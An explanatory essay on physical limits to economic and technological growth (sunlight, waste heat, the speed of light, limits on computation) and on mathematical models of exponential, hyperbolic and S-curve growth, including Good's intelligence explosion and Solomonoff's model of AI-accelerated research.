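# Physical limits to growth and the possibility of a rapid, hard-to-predict transition

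## The question and the terms it needs

The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for about two centuries. It cannot do so forever, because anything people make or run needs energy, gives off heat and takes up room, and nothing travels faster than light. Hardly anyone disputes that these physical limits exist. The open question is how growth will approach them. Growth might fade over centuries, or it might first speed up so much that decades' worth of change arrives in a year or two. Much of the argument over the second possibility concerns artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems that can do research might speed up the research that produces better AI systems.

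In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky illustrates a ceiling on growth with an economy that grows by 2% a year, doubling about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be 3 × 10<sup>70</sup> times its present size. Our galaxy probably holds fewer than 10<sup>70</sup> atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as big as today's. Karnofsky doubts this will happen and thinks it much more likely that new insights and resources will run out first.

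The 8,200-year figure depends entirely on the assumption of 2% annual growth. The number of atoms limits the economy to around 234 doublings, but these could happen at any pace. Karnofsky calculates that growth could last at most about 250 years if the economy doubled every year, and at most 20 years if it doubled every month. A finite limit therefore guarantees that growth ends, but nobody can work out from the limit alone when it will end, at what level, or how fast things will change before then.

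Karnofsky sees three main ways present growth could end: stagnation, an explosion in which growth accelerates until it hits the limits, and collapse after some catastrophe. *This Can Go On*, a reply, adds a fourth outcome that the same limits allow, a "simmer scenario" in which growth slows to between 0.2% and 0.5% a year and stays there for the 25,000 years that civilization remains confined to the Milky Way.

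### The reply that every exponential becomes an S-curve

People who expect nothing extraordinary often argue that exponential growth, which proceeds at a constant percentage rate, always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, which starts the same way, then slows and levels off. They conclude that a steep line on a chart is no reason for excitement.

The premise is true. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten ("sigmoid" is another word for S-curve), accepts it and gives examples. Cases in an epidemic multiply until the virus runs out of people to infect. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits, and then stuck at about 3,500 km/h. The essay's objection is that the curve need not bend just when somebody happens to be looking at the chart. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*,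 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for the S-curve but makes much the same point. It acknowledges that the timing of the flattening matters, and that a limit that applies only once AI has used up the universe's resources would come late. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fit an S-curve to measurements of AI progress but concede that data alone cannot rule out either an S-curve or an exponential.

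Growth that follows an S-curve can level off too late to prevent a worrying increase. Suppose a quantity starts out doubling every two years and has a ceiling a thousand times above its present level. After ten years, a pure exponential would have multiplied it by 32, and the standard S-curve, the logistic, by 31. The gap becomes large only near year 20, when the quantity on the S-curve has already grown about five-hundredfold.

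Growth that follows an S-curve can still include a "technological singularity", in one sense of the term. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, collected nine meanings of the term, including the midpoint of an S-curve, where acceleration gives way to deceleration. Sandberg suggests that if there is a limited amount to discover about nature, this midpoint would mark a historically very brief passage from having almost no technology to having nearly all of it.

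A more careful version of the reply, however, doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) points out that many quantities grow fast for a while and then slow down. World population is his main example. Anyone who predicts an explosion therefore has to show that fast growth will last through many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), not just that physics permits it. Until someone does, Thorstad thinks, the prediction deserves low credence. The arithmetic above doesn't refute this argument, which is about who has the burden of proof.

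### Four kinds of growth

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity increases per unit of time, and the doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at its present rate. Thorstad notes that a rise from 1 to 2 represents the same growth rate as a rise from 2 to 4, although the second adds twice as much. An exponential has a constant growth rate and doubling time, even though it adds more every year and so looks as if it is speeding up.

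In superexponential growth the percentage rate itself rises, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. Hyperbolic growth is the extreme kind of superexponential growth, in which the doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite total. The formula then reaches infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) retells an example that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling the AI systems work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and by the end of year four the formula has gone through infinitely many doublings.

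The table compares this case with three others. All of them start with a doubling time of about two years.

| Kind of growth | First four doublings take | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 years, 2 years, 2 years, 2 years | about 20 years |
| Superexponential, never infinite | 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months | just under 6 years |
| Hyperbolic | 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months | just under 4 years |
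| S-curve with a ceiling at 16 times the start | 2.2 years, 2.4 years, 3.2 years, never | never |

In the second row, doubling times keep shrinking, but too slowly to add up to a finite total, so the formula does not reach infinity at any finite date. In practice, the growth would still feel like an explosion. In the hyperbolic row, much of the growth comes at the very end. The quantity completes its tenth doubling about a day and a half before the singularity. No real quantity could follow that formula all the way to the singularity, so the formula must stop describing reality at some earlier point.

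### Limits on level and limits on rate

A ceiling limits how much of something there can be, and a rate cap limits how quickly anyone can add to it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that a ceiling flattens the growth curve into a horizontal line. A cap on the amount added per year turns the curve into a sloping straight line, and a cap on the percentage added per year turns it into an ordinary exponential. Growth can continue under either cap, but it can no longer accelerate.

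Limits on rate often come from steps that take a minimum amount of time. The same paper gives examples from AI, where redesigning the software tools around a model can take seconds, working out a better way to train one takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades. Physics also limits rate. Sandberg observes that the volume of space colonists can reach grows only with the cube of their travel time, because they cannot outrun light. Even in an endless universe, growth that depended on new territory would eventually fall below any exponential.

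A limit on rate can already apply while a limit on level is still far off. Sandberg (2018) judged that computing power was far from any fundamental technical limit but that communication speed had already reached one. He added that large moving machinery responds slowly no matter how fast the computer controlling it is.

An argument that a fast transition is impossible needs either a limit on rate or a ceiling close to the present level. Calculations about atoms and starlight usually give a ceiling that is very far away. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule out infinite speed and infinite intelligence, but finds it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near what physics allows. He concludes that machines might go far beyond human capacity in a relatively short time. The claim that machines might go that far is about headroom,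 the ratio between the ceiling and the present level. The claim that they might do so in a relatively short time needs separate support, because progress could be very slow even with plenty of headroom.

### What counts as rapid, and as hard to predict

Rapid change is more usefully defined by whether the people and institutions who have to respond can keep up than by a growth rate, because no particular rate marks the threshold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes the worry as change on a timescale "far shorter than what human institutions are designed for". It illustrates this by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in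 the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have led to a different and much riskier course.

According to the paper, if everything sped up equally, history would run the same way, only faster. Problems arise when technology speeds up and people don't. It would be as if technology kept its normal pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

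By this standard, change can be rapid without being superexponential. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up then stayed constant, a decade of progress would arrive every year, but the growth curve would keep its shape. Estimates of the possible speed vary widely. Thorstad reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an AI takeoff "fast" if it takes minutes, hours or days and "moderate" if it takes months or years. Chalmers's argument requires only that much more intelligent machines follow human-level ones within decades, though he thinks "within years" would be a reasonable guess. Parliaments and courts can more or less adapt over decades, but mostly can't over months.

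A transition can be hard to predict in its date, its size or its kind. Size means how many orders of magnitude something grows before it levels off, which is uncertain even if the physical ceiling is known exactly, since growth can stall far below it. A forecaster can give a range for the date and the size, but it is much harder to give one for the kind of change. A forecaster in 1925 who had guessed the next century's economic growth exactly would not have learned from it that the atomic bomb or the internet was coming. Some of the meanings in Sandberg's list concern the kind of change. One treats the singularity as a horizon beyond which present knowledge is no guide, and another as a shift to new forms of organisation, comparable to the first appearance of multicellular life.

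### Good's intelligence explosion

The most discussed candidate for such a transition is the "intelligence explosion" described by the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good wrote that a capable enough machine could "be put to work designing an even better machine". The best-known version of his argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965). There he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest human. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones still, and the resulting explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever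 make".

The mechanism is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he expected it to "transform society in an unimaginable way". He was wrong about the date, and he did not claim to know what kind of change the machine would bring.

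Good argues that machines would design successively better machines, but his argument does not establish how fast this would happen. Each machine might be only slightly better than the one before, or take longer to design. Chalmers therefore distinguishes the intelligence explosion from Solomonoff's "speed explosion", and notes that either could happen without the other. He also distinguishes Good's idea, which does not require infinite speed or intelligence, from a "singularity" in the strict mathematical sense, in which both go to infinity.

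### Two opposite errors

A ceiling on growth does not imply a calm future. The short form of the S-curve reply rests on the mistaken inference that it does, as does an objection to the word "singularity". Sandberg complains that the word has led people to assume that the idea involves a real quantity becoming infinite, and so to dismiss it as unphysical, when few if any of its proponents find infinite progress plausible. A hyperbolic formula that fails in the last month before its predicted infinity can still be right about the preceding four years. If the ceiling is many orders of magnitude up, those four years could contain most of the rise.

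The opposite mistake is to infer an explosion from the shape of a curve. Accelerating growth in the data shows only what happened during the period measured, and an obstacle may stop it soon afterwards. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a measure of AI capability that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the growth rate kept rising by ten points a month, the measure would never reach infinity, though many readers of the economic models would take this for hyperbolic growth and try to estimate the date of the singularity. Three months of data also can't show whether the growth rate will keep rising in the fourth.

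## What physical law limits, and how far away the limits are

### Entropy and the second law

Arguments that growth must stop often begin with entropy, a measure of how far energy has spread into forms that can no longer do work. According to the second law of thermodynamics, entropy never falls in an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings. When a power station burns coal, some of the energy becomes electricity and the rest escapes as heat. The electricity runs lamps and motors and then becomes heat too. All the energy still exists, but it has spread thinly through the air at nearly the temperature of everything else, and no engine can run on it. An isolated system that keeps doing this ends up at one temperature throughout, a state physicists call heat death.

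Earth is not isolated, though. It absorbs sunlight and radiates about the same amount of energy back into space as infrared. For every photon of sunlight that comes in, roughly twenty lower-energy infrared photons go out, and they carry away far more entropy than the sunlight brought. Plants and economies can therefore build up order without breaking the second law. *Economists, listen* (2016), an article on the small trade site Bio Based Press, also argues this against economists who treat Earth as closed, saying that a living system left to itself decays, but sunlight can reverse the decay and even bring lasting improvement.

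The solar system as a whole is still running down. Lozada (2016), an economist, observes that the total rise in entropy between now and the solar system's heat death is fixed, so an economy that raises entropy faster brings heat death nearer. He treats the remaining rise like the ore in a mine, which a planner might want to ration. But the Sun should shine for about another five billion years, and people have little influence on how long it lasts. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and humanity uses about as much energy in a year as Earth receives from the Sun in an hour. On the timescale of economic growth, the important limits are how much energy people can collect each year and how much heat they can get rid of.

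### The entropy argument in economics

The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen made the best-known attempt to derive an economic limit from the second law of thermodynamics, in *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971). Production takes in fuels and ores, degrades them irreversibly, and puts out waste, but he complained that standard economics pictures it as a closed circle that nothing enters or leaves. He argued that because the stock of minerals is finite, Earth's capacity to support people must eventually shrink. His student Herman Daly proposed a steady-state economy as the remedy. Georgescu-Roegen replied that this would only postpone the decline, since mining at a constant rate would still exhaust the minerals.

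Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz, his main opponents among economists, held that people could substitute man-made capital for natural resources. He answered that machines are made of matter and need energy to run, so they cannot replace either.

The standard reply from physics is that Earth receives energy from outside. That answers his argument about energy, but less obviously his argument about minerals, because hardly any matter arrives from space. Romeiro and Sá Earp (2013), in *The Entropy Law and the impossibility of perpetual economic growth*, defend a later version of the argument. They hold that every round of production and recycling must leave some matter and energy behind as waste, since a process without this loss would be a perpetual-motion machine. The waste wears down ecosystems, which may then change too suddenly for markets to adapt. They conclude only that the material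 scale of the economy cannot keep growing.

But the second law still allows scattered copper to be recovered. Gathering it takes energy, which sunlight keeps supplying, so the limit on materials becomes, at least in principle, a limit on energy and heat. Khalil (1991), in *Entropy law and Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen's paradigm*, went further and called the entropy law irrelevant to understanding how natural resources deteriorate. That seems too strong, because the same law guarantees waste heat.

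### Sunlight, waste heat and the speed of light

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) calculates the time left before energy demand reaches a given limit, assuming that demand grows at a constant rate r. After t years, demand has multiplied by e<sup>rt</sup>. It reaches the limit when this multiple equals the headroom, which is the ratio of the limit to current demand. This gives t = k/r, where k is the natural logarithm of the headroom. Physics and geometry largely fix k, but r depends on what people do.

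The world now uses 633 exajoules of energy a year (an exajoule is 10<sup>18</sup> joules). Earth receives about 5.5 million exajoules of sunlight a year, some 8,600 times as much. The natural logarithm of 8,600 is about 9.1, so if demand grew continuously at a rate r, it would match all of that sunlight after 9.1/r years. That is about 300 years at 3% growth and 60 years at 15%. The Sun's whole output is about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> times present demand, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 30.6. Demand would therefore match the Sun's output after about 1,020 years at 3% and 204 years at 15%. Collecting all of that output would require a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, known as a Dyson sphere.

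Heat could become a problem earlier. Energy from fusion, fission or fossil fuels adds heat that Earth would not otherwise receive, and the planet must warm until it radiates the surplus away. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so modest warming sheds a lot of heat, but if energy use keeps growing, the warming eventually becomes large. Nachtrieb and Smith set their limit at the point where Earth reaches 100 °C, the boiling point of water. That gives a k of about 10, or 333 years at 3% annual growth and 67 years at 15%. Including the greenhouse effect, which their formula omits, would bring the date forward by about twenty years at 3%.

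Boiling is a very high limit, and *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) uses two lower ones. Rapid warming of about 6 °C might make the world's biodiversity collapse, and a planet with an average surface temperature of around 57 °C could start losing its water. Waste heat now averages about 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse gases people have added, so it contributes almost nothing to present warming. By the paper's formula, 6 °C of warming from waste heat alone would take about 20 watts per square metre, or 500 times today's level. If waste heat grew by 3% a year, it would reach that level in just over 200 years. Balbi and Lingam find that even 1% annual growth would make a planet like Earth uninhabitable within about 1,000 years.

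Solar power eases this limit but doesn't remove it. A panel mostly uses energy that would have warmed the ground anyway, and adds heat only because it absorbs light that Earth would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam show that perfectly black panels would add about 30% as much heat as a fusion plant delivering the same energy. By the same formula, covering the whole planet with them would warm it by about 27 °C.

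They think a civilization could grow until it destroys its own habitat, stop increasing its energy use, or move its power plants and heavy industry into space. They also mention that it might shade the planet with reflective particles in the air or screens in orbit. Moving industry into space or shading the planet would raise the limit on energy use, though the physics of heat would still apply.

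The speed of light limits growth beyond the Sun. Suppose a civilization lives on the light of all the stars within a sphere. The sphere's volume increases with the cube of its radius, so energy growth of 3% a year requires the radius to grow by 1% a year. At a radius of 100 light years, the edge would have to advance one light year per year, which is the speed of light. At 15% growth, it would have to move that fast at a radius of only 20 light years. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that growth would reach this limit after about 1,340 years at 3% and 237 years at 15%. These dates assume starships that nobody knows how to build. According to Balbi and Lingam, chemical rockets would take around 100,000 years to reach even the neighbouring stars.

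| Limit | Energy use when growth reaches it, as a multiple of today's | Years at 3% | Years at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms Earth by 6 °C | 500 | 210 | 42 |
| All sunlight striking Earth | 8,600 | 300 | 60 |
| Waste heat brings Earth to boiling point | 22,000 | 333 | 67 |
| The Sun's whole output | 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 1,020 | 204 |
| Expansion at the speed of light | 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> at 3%, 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> at 15% | 1,340 | 237 |

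Because of the logarithm, even huge resources add little time. Multiplying a ceiling by ten adds 2.3 to k, which extends growth by 77 years at 3% and 15 years at 15%. Going from Earth's sunlight to the Sun's whole output multiplies the energy supply by two billion and, at 15%, adds 143 years. The oceans hold enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could use as fuel, to meet present demand for about 25 billion years. If demand grew at 3%, the deuterium would last 680 years, and at 15% only 147.

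Nobody could burn deuterium that fast on Earth, because the heat limit comes much sooner. In Nachtrieb and Smith's simulation, demand still rises until the deuterium runs out in 2200, well after the planet would boil according to their own formula. The 15% column also needs some caution, because the simple formula takes the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use and applies it to all energy use from the start. They estimate that AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and expect it to match the rest of the world's electricity consumption only around 2050, so even if AI's use kept growing at 15%, the dates in the column would slip by decades. They add that higher electricity prices or more efficient hardware could slow that growth first.

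The years in the table are the longest that growth could continue at a given rate, not forecasts. Energy use on Earth could double about 13 times before it matched the incoming sunlight, or about nine times before waste heat alone warmed the planet by 6 °C. Nine doublings take about two centuries at 3% a year, but doing them in twenty years would also be consistent with the heat calculation, if people could build power plants that quickly.

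### Limits on computing

Even with a limited energy supply, people can do more with each joule, and computing has the most room for such gains. The best-known bound comes from Rolf Landauer, who showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information at temperature T must release at least k<sub>B</sub>T ln 2 of heat, where k<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules. At this minimum, the sunlight striking Earth could power about 6 × 10<sup>37</sup> erasures a second.

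Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains why erasing a bit dissipates energy. The laws of motion never merge two different states into one, so the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere. If it ends up in the random motion of molecules, entropy rises. An operation that can run backwards, such as flipping a 0 to a 1, loses no information, so physical law sets no minimum on the energy it dissipates. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could perform any computation using only reversible steps. Landauer's bound therefore applies only to erasing information, and a clever enough design could avoid much of that dissipation. It could not avoid all of it, because real machines make errors and correcting them means erasing bits.

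Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, also derived limits that no design can avoid. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system to change from one distinguishable state to another, and that time is shorter when the system has more energy. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. If a one-kilogram computer could use its entire mass as energy for computing, it could perform 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second. Splitting the work among many processors would not raise the total. The number of distinguishable states a machine can be in limits how many bits it can store. For one kilogram in one litre, Lloyd estimates a limit of about 10<sup>31</sup> bits.

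This machine is unlikely ever to be practical. Its memory would be a plasma at several hundred million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. A kilogram of ordinary matter, storing one bit on each atomic nucleus, might still reach 10<sup>40</sup> operations a second. Lloyd estimated that laptops around 2000 performed about 10<sup>10</sup>. If computing power kept doubling roughly every two years, as Moore's law describes, laptops would take about 250 years to cover the forty orders of magnitude to the absolute limit. Lloyd thought it highly unlikely that the trend would last that long.

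An even more remote limit comes from cosmology. The universe's expansion is accelerating, so distant galaxies will eventually recede too fast for any signal to reach us. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, ask how much computing anybody could do before then. They imagine a civilization that sends out self-replicating machines at almost the speed of light to turn all the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. Only an eighth of the volume inside the cosmic horizon is close enough for this to work, and the expansion weakens the returning beams to about an eighth of their energy on average. That leaves one sixty-fourth of the energy inside the horizon. Empty space in such a universe also has a minimum temperature, which sets the minimum energy needed to process a bit. Dividing the available energy by this minimum gives 1.35 × 10<sup>120</sup> bits for the whole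 future.

That number is comparable to Lloyd's estimate, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, of all the computation the universe has performed so far. Reaching it would take only about 400 doublings of computing power, or 600 years at one doubling every 18 months. Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law cannot last longer than that for any civilization.

The estimate assumes that the dark energy behind the acceleration stays constant. If it grows stronger, the limit tightens. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman call reversible computing, which produces almost no heat, the only remaining hope for life that lasts forever. But they doubt that it would help conscious beings, who have to observe their surroundings and, because their memories are finite, forget things.

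### Whether the economy can outgrow its energy supply

A ceiling on energy doesn't automatically cap economic output, because output isn't measured in joules or bits. *Econophysics* (2011), a survey of physics and economics, explains that in mainstream growth theory, technological progress drives growth, which has no built-in limit as long as new ideas keep arriving. In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Thomas Murphy argues that growth is limited anyway.

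Murphy starts by assuming that energy use grows 2.3% a year, which is close to the average of the past century and equal to a factor of ten every hundred years. At that rate, people would use as much energy as all the sunlight reaching Earth in just over 400 years, and as much as the Sun's entire output in 1,300. Murphy presents this as absurd and expects energy growth to end far sooner, perhaps within decades, as fossil fuels run down.

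To keep growing on a fixed supply of energy, the economy would have to use less and less energy per dollar of output. Economists call this decoupling, and some of it is already happening. Worldwide, energy use per dollar falls by about 1% a year, which is why output can grow by 3% while energy use grows by 2%. Murphy thinks there is little room left to improve efficiency. Electric motors already turn 80% to 90% of the energy they use into motion, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light.

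That leaves activities that need almost no resources, such as counselling or trading fine art. Murphy supposes that they make up half the economy when physical growth stops, and that the whole economy keeps growing tenfold each century. Physical goods would then account for 5% of output after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food, energy and materials would become almost free relative to income, even though their supply could not grow. Murphy finds this ludicrous, since one rich person could buy up the entire supply and raise the price. He expects the price of necessities to settle at some minimum share of income, and growth to stop once it does. If the non-physical share could not exceed 75%, the economy would double only once after physical growth stopped.

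The weakest step in Murphy's argument is the one about prices. In his example, people spend as much on physical goods after 200 years as before, but their incomes are a hundred times larger, so those goods take a smaller share of spending. Murphy's conclusion depends on whether people that rich would compete for the same land, energy and materials. If they did, prices would rise and he would be right. If they mostly wanted new services and experiences, the economy could grow a good deal further, though not forever. An argument that doesn't involve energy supports Murphy on this last point.

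### How much value an atom can hold

*This Can't Go On* makes that argument by calculating that after 8,200 years of 2% growth, each atom in the galaxy would have to support several economies the size of today's. This assumption is generous, because light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so nobody could reach more than a fraction of its atoms in 8,200 years. Karnofsky infers that there is room for at most 82 more centuries of growth this fast, unless centuries of decline come in between, and that this century is therefore probably among the 80 or so fastest-growing ever. We can't predict from the number of atoms whether stagnation, explosion or collapse will follow.

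Many readers objected that value is not proportional to atoms. A better song uses no more matter than a worse one, so they argued that creativity could keep raising the quality of life without using more material. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky grants that this is conceivable. If somebody invented an experience that the market valued at 10<sup>85</sup> dollars, a single person having it would make the economy large enough. But the experience would have to be so good that, roughly speaking, a buyer would accept near-certain death for one chance in 10<sup>71</sup> of having it. If one person for every atom in the galaxy took that gamble, they would probably all lose.

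He also supposes, implausibly, that the best second of somebody's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. He then imagines a year made up entirely of such seconds, with every atom in the galaxy being a person who lives through that year. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach this level in 9,150 years. After another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to be 20 billion times better still.

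Karnofsky's argument isn't a mathematical proof, and he says he never meant it as one. Nobody knows how much value a given amount of matter can hold, so the number of atoms doesn't set an exact ceiling on the economy. But anyone who predicts millennia of steady 2% growth now has to justify it, since the only evidence for it is a trend a couple of centuries old. The objection also gives little reason to expect a calm future. An economy worth that much would require knowing how to arrange matter to produce as much value as possible. Karnofsky thinks a civilization with such knowledge would rearrange the galaxy and approach the limits quickly, instead of improving by 2% a year for thousands of years.

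## How growth can speed up sharply and still stop at a ceiling

If a civilization is to approach its limits quickly, as Karnofsky expects, its growth has to speed up first. The simplest equations for growth that can speed up have the form

dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>

Here A is the quantity that grows, such as output or computing power, and the left side is its yearly gain. The constant k sets the initial speed, and the exponent r sets the strength of the feedback. When r = 1, doubling A doubles the yearly gain, so the percentage rate stays at k and growth is exponential. When r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the yearly gain, so the percentage rate rises as A grows.

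Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.03, so that growth starts at 3% a year for every value of r. With r = 2, the doublings take 16.7 years, 8.3 years, 4.2 years and so on, each half as long as the one before. Together they take 33.3 years, and the solution, A = 1/(1 − 0.03t), reaches infinity then. With r = 1.1, the speed-up is hard to notice because each doubling takes only 7% less time than the last. But the doubling times still shrink by a constant proportion, so they add up to a finite total of 333 years. In general, the singularity comes after 1/((r − 1)k) years, which grows without limit as r falls towards 1.

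### A worked example with a ceiling

The usual way to add a ceiling K is to multiply the right side by 1 − A/K. This factor is almost 1 while A is small, one half when A is at half the ceiling, and zero at the ceiling, where growth stops. With r = 1 the result is the logistic curve. With r = 2 it is

dA/dt = 0.03A²(1 − A/K)

A can no longer reach infinity, because it cannot pass K, but its growth still speeds up before it slows. The percentage growth rate, 0.03A(1 − A/K), rises to a peak of 0.03K/4 when A reaches half the ceiling. On the logistic curve, by contrast, the percentage rate only falls, from about 3% at the start to zero at the ceiling.

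| Ceiling K | Years to half the ceiling, logistic | Years to half the ceiling, r = 2 | Peak growth rate per year, r = 2 | Doubling time at the peak, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73 | 34 | 7.5% | 9 years |
| 100 | 153 | 34 | 75% | 11 months |
| A million | 460 | 33 | 750,000% | 49 minutes |
| A trillion | 921 | 33 | 750 billion % | 3 milliseconds |

As with the energy limits, each extra factor of ten in the ceiling adds about 77 years on the logistic curve, so the room left to grow largely determines when growth nears the ceiling. With r = 2 and a high ceiling, however, the first tenfold rise takes 30 years, the second three years, the third under four months and the fourth 11 days. Nearly all of that time passes while the level is still low and the ceiling has almost no effect. Raising the ceiling therefore hardly changes when growth nears it, but increases the peak speed in direct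 proportion.

With a ceiling of 10, growth speeds up from about 3% to 7.5% a year, a rate that some countries have sustained for decades. With a ceiling of 100, the quantity doubles in under a year at its fastest. Growth also stops more abruptly when the ceiling is higher. Climbing from half the ceiling to 99% of it takes 19 years if the ceiling is 10, less than two years if it is 100, and less than two hours if it is a million.

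Nobody builds anything that doubles every 49 minutes, let alone every three milliseconds, so some limit on the rate of growth would have to take over long before that point. But the ceiling itself does not prevent growth from speeding up sharply. The nearest limit on energy use is a 500-fold increase, at which waste heat would warm Earth by 6 °C. Even if energy use followed the r = 2 equation only up to that limit, it would be doubling in about ten weeks at its peak growth rate of 375% a year. There is no particular reason to think energy use would follow that equation.

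Headroom affects the date more when the feedback is weak. With r = 1.1, the quantity reaches half the ceiling after about 250 years if K is a million and 313 years if K is a trillion. Growth peaks at 8.5% a year in the first case and 34% a year in the second.

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) leaves physical limits out of its equations because they are so high. Its worked example supports that choice for estimating a date, but not for estimating a peak speed. In the example, AI doubles in ability every 18 months and takes ten years to match human engineers, who start out a hundred times better. AI then takes over its own design, r jumps from 1 to 2, and the singularity follows 26 months later. If the initial gap between AI and the engineers were 100,000 times larger, the singularity would be delayed by less than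 25 years.

### Ceilings that growth itself raises

People have often raised the ceiling on population through farming, vaccines and fossil fuels, and a larger population can make more such advances. Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001) adds this effect to a version of the logistic equation in which the percentage growth rate is proportional to the unused room, K − p, where p is the population and K is the ceiling. If K were fixed, growth would stop as p approached it. In the paper's model, K instead rises faster than the population, in proportion to p<sup>δ</sup> with δ above 1. K soon becomes so much larger than p that subtracting p makes little difference, and growth becomes hyperbolic, with a yearly gain proportional to p<sup>1+δ</sup>.

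Johansen and Sornette, who fit curves of this kind to historical data, treat the singularity as an idealisation that marks an abrupt change of regime. They expect friction and the finite size of the world to round the curve off before that point, so the population stays finite. Their result also depends on the assumption that raising the ceiling makes the population grow faster even when it is still far below the old ceiling.

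*Punctuated Evolution due to Delayed Carrying Capacity* (Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette, 2009) uses an equation without that assumption. The ceiling is a natural allowance, *a*, plus *b* times the population at an earlier date, because improvements take time to have an effect. In the basic case, the percentage growth rate can never exceed a fixed maximum, however high the ceiling rises.

If b is between 0 and 1, the population levels off at a/(1 − b). Suppose nature has room for one billion people, and every billion people eventually create room for another 0.9 billion. The first billion make room for 0.9 billion more, who make room for a further 0.81 billion, and the total approaches ten billion. With b = 0.99 it would approach 100 billion, and with b above 1 it would never stop growing. When growth raises its own ceiling like this, a small error in b can change the estimated headroom tenfold.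 But even unlimited growth is only exponential on average in this case, so a rising ceiling doesn't cause an explosion by itself.

The delay also turns the curve into a staircase of S-curves, as the population fills the available room, stops growing, and resumes growing when the ceiling rises. Somebody living during a plateau could not tell from the curve whether growth would resume. *Selected Topics of Social Physics* (2023), a later review, suggests that firms and other organisations might grow in the same way.

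Growth can also lower its own ceiling, for example when people destroy the habitat they depend on. Yukalov and colleagues find that if the damage is severe and its effects arrive late enough, the population overshoots and crashes in widening swings until it reaches zero in a finite time.

It also matters whether a ceiling blocks growth or only pulls it back. In *Oscillatory Finite-Time Singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture*, Ide and Sornette combine a growth rate that feeds on itself with a pull towards a fixed level. The quantity swings above and below that level faster and faster, and can still reach a singularity. A physical limit such as the supply of sunlight is stricter, since nobody can collect more sunlight than arrives.

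### Solomonoff's model of research that speeds itself up

An exponent above 1 needs a cause. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, proposed one for computing. He let c stand for the size of the computer science community, counting both people and AI systems, with the human community as 1. Every year c rises by the amount of money spent on AI multiplied by the computing power each dollar buys. Computing power per dollar, in turn, improves at a percentage rate proportional to c. Combining the two gives

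dc/dt = (k/2)(c² − 1) + R

where R is the rate of spending. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy as much research capacity as the whole human field. Solomonoff set k at 0.173, so that human researchers alone would double computing power per dollar every four years. The squared term means that feedback eventually has the strength r = 2, and c goes to infinity for any positive R.

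He calculated that this would take 4.62 years with R = 1, 11.11 years with R = 0.1 and 21.51 years with R = 0.01, so cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times longer.

Solomonoff estimated that hardware equal to a human brain cost about ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the field, would have cost 100 billion dollars then but only 100 million forty years later. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, and his equation then reaches infinity in about 11 years. "Though infinity is a bit high", he wrote, he thought a hundredfold increase in those 11 years was very likely. By his equation, the field would reach that size only about six weeks before the singularity.

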